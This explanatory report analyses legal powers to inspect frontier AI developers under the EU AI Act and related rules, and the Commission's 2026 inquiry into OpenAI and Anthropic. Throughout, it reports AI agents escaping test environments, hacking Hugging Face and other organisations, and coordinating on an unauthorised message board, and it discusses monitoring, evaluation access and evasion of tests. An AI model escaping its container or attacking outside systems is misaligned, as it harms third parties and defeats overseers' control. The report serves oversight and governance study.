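# Government inspection of frontier AI developers: legal powers, their limits and the use of findings as evidence

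## Inspection powers and the questions they raise

In government inspections of frontier AI developers, a public authority, or someone acting for it, examines companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, and sometimes by its revenue or spending. Officials may want to test a model, read the company's records about it, or find out how staff decided it was safe enough to use.

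AI models that only a developer's employees use leave hardly any evidence for outsiders, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), whereas customers complain about products on sale and researchers probe them. These internal models often run with fewer safeguards than the versions customers get, and with wider permissions, for instance to write experimental code or launch training runs. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a testing environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

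### Five routes into a company

An information request is a legal demand that a company hand over documents or answer questions. It can cover anything the company has written down, from safety policies to the logs of a single test run. But officials have to know what to ask for, and the company's own staff prepare the answer. A request without legal force is weaker still, because the company does not have to answer it. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led such a letter asking Anthropic for logs and other details of several cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic replied two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote back that the company had not released the logs or said how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed-off part of a computer system where it should stay.

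Model evaluation is the testing of an AI model by or for a regulator, using access the developer must provide. Testers give the model questions or tasks and study its responses, for example to see whether it can exploit a flaw in real software or takes actions nobody assigned. The results don't directly show what the company knew or what its other models did. Even for the tested model, they may not apply in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, warned that it is very hard to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. Testers are also short of time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's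 Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice expects at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

In an on-site inspection, officials enter a company's premises to examine records, equipment or systems. They can compare written procedures with what staff do and find things the company would not have thought, or wished, to send. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as the most straightforward way to verify claims about data centres, with a long precedent in nuclear safeguards. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Market authorities in the EU can already make unannounced visits to check some AI systems, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

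Under a mandatory third-party audit, the law requires a developer to pay an independent private body to review it. From January 2028, Illinois will require such audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Auditors can in principle examine a developer's internal workings in detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists board minutes, approval emails, incident reports, records of computing use and staff interviews among the material an audit might need. The government, however, learns all this second-hand. Under the paper's proposal, the public gets a summary, the company's board gets the full report, and regulators get the full report only in some cases.

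Testing by agreement does not rely on legal compulsion, and it can go further than many statutes would. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text those models generate before an answer. Government institutes also test by agreement, so a developer can refuse. Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A developer that agrees to testing still sets the terms. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They worked from seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

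### Levels of access to a model

What officials find depends on how much of the system they can access, whichever route they take. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Two terms help to describe these levels. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the values it computes internally while processing an input.

| Access | What the examiner can use | What it can reveal |
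|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Abilities and failures that prompting brings out |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | More exact estimates of ability, and some hidden behaviour |
| White-box | Weights, all activations, architecture | Capabilities that never surface in answers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, logs, organisational records | What the company did and knew, and what its models did in the past |

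Researchers use these labels differently, including when they classify logs. Brundage and colleagues put logs outside the box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count them as grey-box material, together with prompts and records of an agent's actions. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for internal signals and the ability to retrain the model on new data, and do not mention logs under that heading. If a statute or contract provided for "grey-box access" without defining it, an inspector and a developer could disagree about whether the inspector may open the logs.

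Logs can be more useful than the model itself for reconstructing an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs with the assistant's instructions and replay the parts it controls. The company that made the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data. An outside regulator with only the outputs must infer the cause by experiment, so its conclusion is much less certain. Testing the model later may not help, because the provider may have updated it without notice.

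How much access inspectors need is disputed. Apollo Research (2026), which itself evaluates models, argued in May that without deeper access governments may soon find it hard to verify developers' claims about loss of control. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the general question experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job and varied how much of the target model's internals each network received, how many queries it could use, and how large it was.

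The value of internal access depended on the task. For measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than internal access. For catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, internal access was decisive. Lie detection fell between the two. Across four language models, networks given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, they scored 0.92. With full access and all the data, the score rose to 0.99, but it was only 0.67 on kinds of lies not included in training. The first two experiments used small classifiers that the team had built, so they are weak evidence for rules about frontier models. Still, they suggest that a lawmaker who calls deep access necessary should specify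 the tasks that require it.

Even with deep access to one model, inspectors also cannot see what the rest of the company is doing. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the confidence they justify. A few weeks of testing through an interface, which costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, can find dangerous capabilities but will miss undisclosed systems. Months of work on direct evidence, which costs perhaps $1 million or more, can expose a gap between policy and practice in the areas the auditors sample, but can still miss a hidden training run. To uncover most deliberate concealment, auditors would need white-box access to every model and interviews with all relevant staff. Brundage and colleagues did not think such audits were feasible in January 2026.

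### Powers and their scope

Under the rule of law, a public authority may do only what some law permits, whereas a private person may do anything the law does not forbid. A regulator that wants to enter an office, copy a log or compel an answer must therefore be able to point to a provision that allows it, however strong the technical case for access. Lawyers call an act outside an authority's powers *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

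Most disputes are about the scope of an inspection power, not whether it exists. Scope is the range of companies, models, activities and purposes that the power covers, and a law can be broad on one of these and narrow on another. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials request code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper read the bill as enforceable only against systems that a developer has released outside the company, which would exclude any model used only internally, however dangerous.

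If a company consents to an inspection, officials need no power of entry, so testing by agreement can go ahead without a statute. But a company that opens its systems for one purpose has not obviously agreed to their inspection for another. Consent to an inspection also does not give officials the power to punish, so a fine needs a separate legal basis.

### One example, four questions

Suppose a law allows a regulator to evaluate one released model for cyber risk, the risk that the model will attack computer systems or help people do so. The regulator's staff receive employee-level access for the evaluation, so they can open roughly what the developer's employees can. While using this access, they read logs of a safety incident that involved a different, unreleased model and that the developer never reported. The regulator fines the developer for failing to report the incident.

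The access in this invented example is plausible. Anthropic has voluntarily promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI made a similar voluntary pledge, though the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements it signed in November 2026 fell short of that pledge.

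The example assumes that the law required a report, but reporting duties can be narrow. California's frontier AI law covers only "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger it, because the definition depends on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

Four questions arise, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

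**Does the power exist?** The law in the example refers to evaluating a model. Its wording determines whether that includes a right to employee accounts and stored logs, or only to an interface for questioning the model. If the developer supplied the accounts without being required to, the regulator may be relying on consent for part of its inspection.

**Did this inspection stay within the power?** The law authorised a study of cyber risk in a released product, but the logs concerned another model and the fine concerned reporting. The regulator might argue that the two models shared safeguards, so a failure in one was relevant to the other. It might also matter whether its staff came across the file during ordinary work or went looking for it.

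**Can findings obtained outside the inspection power support a fine or an order?** Exclusion of evidence is a court's refusal to let an authority rely on material it obtained unlawfully. It removes the incentive to exceed inspection powers, but without the logs there may be no other way to prove that the incident took place. A court might also treat a fine for failing to report the incident differently from an order to make the unreleased model safe.

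Derivative evidence is evidence that an authority found only because of earlier material it had obtained unlawfully. Suppose the regulator stops reading the unlawfully obtained logs, sends a proper information request for the incident file, and receives it. The regulator obtained the file lawfully, but knew to ask for it only because of what its staff had read in the logs. A court that excludes the logs must still decide whether to exclude the file.

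A purpose limit is a rule that information gathered for one purpose may not be used for another. It can apply even if the inspectors broke no rule in gathering the information. The developer could then accept that the staff were entitled to read all the logs but still contest the fine, because the regulator had collected the logs to assess cyber risk.

**Does cooperation earn protection?** A safe harbour is a rule that removes or reduces liability for a party that meets stated conditions, such as prompt disclosure. Brundage and colleagues have in mind regimes in which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. The developer in the example gave wide access to its systems and was worse off for it, so the next developer's lawyers will probably advise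 the narrowest access the law allows. But this developer had not disclosed the incident before somebody else read the logs. Safe harbour rules need to specify whether giving inspectors access counts as disclosing whatever they find, or whether the company must report it first.

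## The European Union's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and for general-purpose AI models, the trained networks that many of those products run on. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must generally document it. Developers of the most capable models, which are classed as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Commission guidance lists four such dangers, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*: AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control over a model, AI cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

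Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on models, through its AI Office. The rules have applied to developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which AI Office staff go through a developer's practices with the developer, and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

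### Requests, evaluations and orders

An information request needs the least justification. Under the current text of *Article 91*, the European Commission can, without suspecting a breach, ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, or for any further information needed to assess its compliance. The Commission may also send a request to help the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel gives good reasons. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answers.

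Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess the developer's compliance if its requests for information have not produced enough. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first requesting information. Such an investigation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel but does not require one. In both cases, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. The Commission may request access through an API (a software interface for querying a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

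Under the AI Act, the cyber-risk evaluation in the invented example would be an investigation of systemic risk. The purpose and reasons stated in the request would then be the natural standard for judging whether staff had gone beyond its scope. An evaluation to assess compliance would let them examine more, since the duty to report incidents is part of compliance. But even then, Article 92 provides for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the logs were about another, unreleased model.

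Article 93 allows the Commission to request corrective measures where necessary and appropriate. It may ask a developer to fix problems with its documentation, copyright policy or EU representation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also ask for measures against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not specify what a request must contain. If the developer offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

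These measures would be of little use against the unreleased model in the example. The regulator has evaluated a different model, so it has no evaluation to support an order to reduce the unreleased model's risks. An order to withdraw the unreleased model would also achieve nothing, because the developer has never put it on the market.

Refusal carries the same maximum fine under all three articles. Article 101 sets it at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently ignored an information request or answered it misleadingly, withheld access to a model, failed to carry out a corrective measure, or broke the Act's rules on models.

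If a developer would rather pay a fine than open its systems, the Commission cannot call in the police to gain access to a model or impose a daily penalty that grows until the developer complies. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its sentence on how to set amounts, but none of the provisions on models creates such payments.

### Procedural rights, confidentiality and the size of fines

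Article 94 gives developers, with the necessary changes, the procedural rights that companies have when market authorities inspect ordinary products. Under Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), authorities must state the exact grounds for any measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must also hear the company before acting and give it at least ten working days to respond, though they may skip this hearing in urgent cases.

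Article 78 protects trade secrets, including source code, and restricts what data authorities collect. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them to request "only data that is strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers, and to delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A developer could cite the necessity requirement against a demand for employee accounts that give access to far more than the evaluation requires.

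Article 78 is a weak purpose limit, however. It restricts what the Commission may request and how long it may keep the data, but it does not expressly forbid a second use while the Commission holds the data. In the example, the regulator could say that it still needed the logs when it decided on the fine. The developer would reply that the regulator had obtained the logs to study cyber risk in another model, if it had any right to them at all. Article 78 sets no consequence for a breach, so a developer that won this argument would still have to find a remedy elsewhere.

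The reporting duty may be narrower than the example assumes. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent broke out of its container but did no damage, the escape would probably not qualify. The Act also exempts some research and testing before release, and this exemption might cover the unreleased model altogether.

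Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and gives the developer credit for binding commitments and for commitments under codes of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These factors do not include cooperation or self-reporting, although the separate list for AI systems in Article 99 includes both. The Commission can still give a model developer credit for either, since any fine must be proportionate, but no provision guarantees it.

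### The implementing regulation of July 2026

Articles 92 and 101 require the Commission to adopt implementing acts (detailed rules for applying a law) on evaluations and on the procedure for fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers both. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must now specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so that a developer cannot comply through a connection too slow to be useful. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It may include:

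- APIs and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it
- all levels of access that the developer's own employees have.

This goes well beyond black-box testing. The hosting infrastructure may also hold stored logs.

The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging that would record what officials do with the model, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could watch the tests and train its model to pass them. But in the example, those logs might be the developer's only proof that the regulator's staff had opened files about another model. The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own record and give it to the developer.

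The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can do so through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider factors including shared ownership and contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. A developer may object in writing that an expert does not meet the criteria, but cannot veto the appointment.

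The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. To order them, it must make a prima facie (first-sight) finding of a breach, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects.

Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and may ask for more time. It can also ask for access to the file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Named outside lawyers and experts, whom the Commission binds to secrecy, can generally see the rest of the file unredacted, except the Commission's internal documents. If the developer suspects that staff overstepped, it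 may be unable to see notes on how they conducted the evaluation, because those may well count as internal.

The Commission has five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time during which the matter is before the Court. The Commission then has another five years to collect the fine.

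The regulation has no rule on excluding evidence. The closest provision says that the secrecy of internal documents does not prevent the Commission from using information "necessary to prove an infringement". That provision covers only confidentiality, so a developer objecting to evidence from outside an evaluation's scope would have to rely on the case law of the EU courts. The regulation does include an explicit purpose limit, but it applies to the developer, which may use documents from the file only in the same proceedings and related ones.

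### Does the implementing regulation go beyond the Act?

The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, passed the AI Act. The Commission wrote the implementing regulation, and the EU treaties limit what such a regulation may contain. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), implementing acts are for applying a law uniformly. If the legislature wants the Commission to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, it must expressly delegate that power under Article 290.

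*Parliament v Commission* (2014) is a central Court of Justice case on the limits of implementing acts. Parliament challenged the Commission's detailed rules for EURES, a European network of employment services, arguing that some of them belonged in legislation. The Court held that an implementing act must respect the law's essential general aims, must be necessary or appropriate for applying the law, and may not amend or supplement it, even on minor points. Parliament lost because, according to Counsel's *European Parliament v European Commission*, the rules fitted the law's general aims and the Commission had stayed within its powers. A later case note, *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post-Lisbon*, cites the judgment for the principle that an implementing act cannot amend a legislative one. In a dispute over the AI Act, a developer could therefore cite that principle,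 while the Commission could point out that the Court upheld the EURES rules.

The AI Act's provision on access to models explicitly mentions source code. Weights are the substance of a model, so access to them is hard to distinguish from access to the model. A developer's legal challenge to a demand for either would probably fail.

The Commission's power to require access to hosting infrastructure, or the access an employee has, is less certain, because a server is not a model and an employee's account can open email, incident files and other models. The Commission's strongest argument is that Article 92 allows "further appropriate technical means", of which source code is only one example. Article 92 also instructs the Commission to set out the "detailed arrangements and the conditions" of evaluations. However, the implementing regulation merely lists what access *may* include, and elsewhere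 it ties access to elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that are necessary for the evaluation's objectives.

The Commission could also argue that some audit tasks depend on internal access, as Goyal and colleagues found. It could add that a committee of member-state representatives gave the draft a favourable opinion, although that opinion cannot give the Commission a legal power it otherwise lacks.

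This defence probably saves the provision, but only if "employee-level access" means the access that employees have to the model under evaluation. On that reading, the regulation gives the Commission no right to browse the rest of the company, and the access does not cover the logs in the example. If the Commission claimed the wider meaning to use the logs, it would weaken its case that the regulation merely fills in details.

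The Act has no provision on disabling logs during an evaluation. The Commission can argue that this is a condition of the evaluation, because a test that the developer can watch may be worthless. A developer could respond that the Act separately requires it to protect a model with systemic risk against intruders, and that access logs are part of that protection. A court might uphold a rule that logs be disabled but still strike down a decision that disabled more logging than the evaluation required.

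Interim measures are the weakest part of the regulation, because none of the Act's provisions on models mentions them. The regulation cites two legal bases. One concerns evaluations, and the other concerns "proceedings" that may lead to a fine, but interim measures come before any proceedings open. The legislature wrote such measures into the law where it wanted them. Article 79 of the AI Act grants them to national authorities for AI systems, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, grants them to the Commission.

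The Commission's best reply is that it could already have a model restricted or withdrawn under Article 93, without a prior hearing in an emergency, so the regulation would only add safeguards by requiring urgency and a prima facie breach. But Article 93 does not authorise the Commission to adopt implementing acts. If the reply is right, the new rule is also largely unnecessary, since the Commission could use Article 93 directly. It might be wise to do so, because Article 101 expressly penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93" and does not mention interim measures.

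A developer can raise these objections once the Commission has fined it. It would have two months to challenge the fine before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and could argue under Article 277 TFEU that the relevant rule in the implementing regulation is unlawful. If the argument succeeds, the court disregards the rule in that case and annuls the fine to the extent that it depends on the rule, but the regulation formally stays in force. This route matters because companies can rarely challenge a general rule directly, and the deadline for challenging this regulation directly passed in October 2026.

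How much the plea helps depends on what the fine is for. A developer fined for refusing employee-level access could challenge the rule behind the demand, and the Commission would then have to rely on the wording of Article 92. In the example, the fine is for failing to report an incident, so the developer would also have to show that the fine depended on the access rule. That again raises the question of whether the court would disregard the logs.

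Article 277 can be used only to challenge general rules. The Commission's decision demanding access is addressed to one company, and if that company does not challenge it within two months, it normally cannot do so later when contesting a fine. A court challenge does not suspend the demand unless a judge orders the suspension. A developer that thinks a demand is unlawful therefore has to act promptly. Challenging the decision does not help if it was lawful but Commission staff later went beyond what it authorised.

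### Entering a developer's premises

The Commission has no power to carry out on-site inspections for general-purpose models as such. Articles 91 to 93 let it ask questions, test models and request measures, but do not let it enter premises. The implementing regulation does not add that power.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, Chapter V* (2019), which governs product checks generally, allows market authorities to inspect without notice and enter any premises that a company uses for its business. Article 74 of the AI Act extends these rules to AI systems by treating them as products, but does not mention models.

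In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office the same powers over some AI systems. It rewrote Article 75 and added four articles after it. The Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in its group. A chatbot that OpenAI or Anthropic builds on its own model would be a typical case. The Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

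For these systems, the AI Office's officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help them, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the Office's decision.

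| | General-purpose models | AI systems built on the developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Orders to preserve data | No | Yes |
| Source code | One of the permitted means of access | For high-risk systems, only if other checks fall short |
| Cost of refusal | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
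| Purpose limit | Deletion once the purpose is served | Use only for the purpose of the AI Act |
| Cooperation and self-reporting | Not among the listed factors for a fine | Among the listed factors |

The AI Office cannot simply use the inspection power to investigate a model, because it holds the power for tasks under the Act's section on AI systems, and its tasks concerning models are in another section. There is also little to inspect for now. As *Regulating AI Agents* notes, most duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and the Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027 or later. Until then, an inspection of a chatbot would mainly concern prohibited practices and transparency, for example whether the company labels AI-generated content. Officials may enter only premises in the EU, and the largest frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States.

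Still, a lawful inspection of a chatbot could turn up evidence about the model underneath it. The new purpose limit would not prevent the Commission from using that evidence, because it allows any use for the purpose of the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models. The limit would protect the developer against use of the evidence under other laws, such as competition law. A developer might object that an inspection of its product was a pretext for investigating its model. This objection has some support in one of the Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), under which the Office may not get round the limits on a specific power by relying on a more general one. But that recital is about the Office's powers over AI systems, so it could be applied to models only by analogy.

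### Enforcement staff

The Next Web reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing as fast as its tasks. The Office and its outside evaluators also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, when the Commission could not yet fine a developer for refusing.

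Because it has so few staff, the Commission will probably rely on outside experts for its evaluations. But the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models, such as METR, gained much of it by working with the developers. Depending on the terms, such work may count as a contractual relationship that the Commission has to consider before it appoints an expert.

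## The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Its inquiry into those incidents depends on whether a developer has any duties under the AI Act for a model it is still testing, which the Act leaves unclear.

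### From talks to formal requests

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Citing OpenAI's own account, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company had seen models getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run.

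Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have run in a simulation. According to the French technology site KultureGeek, a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given the models real internet access.

Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, officials said they were in talks with both and would see whether to follow up more formally, according to Foo's Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

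The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. One set of questions went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data, which were unrelated to the incidents. The other went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

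On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents of loss of control, according to the European Commission. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. She named no companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), but Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

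Bloomberg also dates the questions about the incidents to October, and KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, so the Commission probably sent general questions in August and specific ones in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November.

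On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. As of 6 December the Commission had not opened any. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

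### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before the company places them on the market or puts them into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never had rogue agents in mind. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by Küsters for the think tank cep, also concludes that the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside the Act's reporting rules.

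But the exemption ends once a model is on the market, and at least one of the models in the OpenAI incident was. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released there. If so, OpenAI cannot rely on Article 2(8) for that model merely because it was running a test at the time. The second model is harder for the Commission because OpenAI had not released it, and OpenAI blamed it for the breach in its technical report. The Commission would have to show that GPT-5.6 Sol played a real part, or that OpenAI had assessed its risks badly. Anthropic's position also depends largely on which Claude models took part and whether they were on sale in the EU at the time.

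The Commission seems to want a wider rule. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official counted the Hugging Face breach as such a case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

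The comparison is a reason to regulate escapes, but it does not show that the Act covers them. The Act's rules on models apply to a company that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with an agent. The Act does not list effects in the EU as another trigger for these rules.

The last sentence of Article 2(8) helps the Commission somewhat, because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. An agent attacking a real company is no longer in a simulation. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which the developer runs outside the laboratory to collect data and check compliance, and neither company meant to run such a trial. A court would have to read the exclusion more broadly than the Act's definition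 to apply it to an accident.

Article 55 offers a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to:

- evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that may stem from a model's *development*
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

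The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this wording. This argument is also easier to defend than the claim that an escaped model has entered the market, because the breach would be in how the company prepared and supervised its tests.

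But Articles 2(8) and 55 can be reconciled in a way that helps the developers. A company would take on the duties when it releases a model, and must by then have dealt with the risks that arose during the model's development. It would owe nothing for a model it never released. The Commission could reply that recital 114 of the Act calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release, so at least some duties must begin earlier. Its guidelines of July 2025 also treat further training by the same company as part of the same model's life cycle. If OpenAI's unreleased model was a further-trained version of one already on sale, the Commission could argue that the two were the same model under the Act. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the argument fails if OpenAI trained the model from scratch.

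The dates also complicate any fine. OpenAI's agents broke out between May and July, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. Developers' duties already applied then, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of an offence, and EU courts apply that principle to competition fines. The Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if it could show a breach that continued into August, for example because a company still had not corrected its risk assessment. That may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed since the incidents.

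### Models that only employees use

A developer may run a model inside the company for months without selling it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that such internal deployment already falls under the Act in most cases. Apollo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts training and experiments before any deployment, but thinks the exemption ends when the company puts the model to use, even if only its own staff use it.

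The argument is fairly simple for AI systems. The Act covers a company that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system for the company's own use in the EU. Apollo adds that the Act could apply if EU-based staff use an internal system or use output that the system produces abroad.

The argument needs another step for general-purpose models, because the Act's provision on scope mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service. Apollo relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and markets that system or puts it into service. Frontier developers rarely use a model without connecting it to tools, files and permissions, which makes it part of a system. On Apollo's reading, the Act would therefore cover a model built into an internal coding agent.

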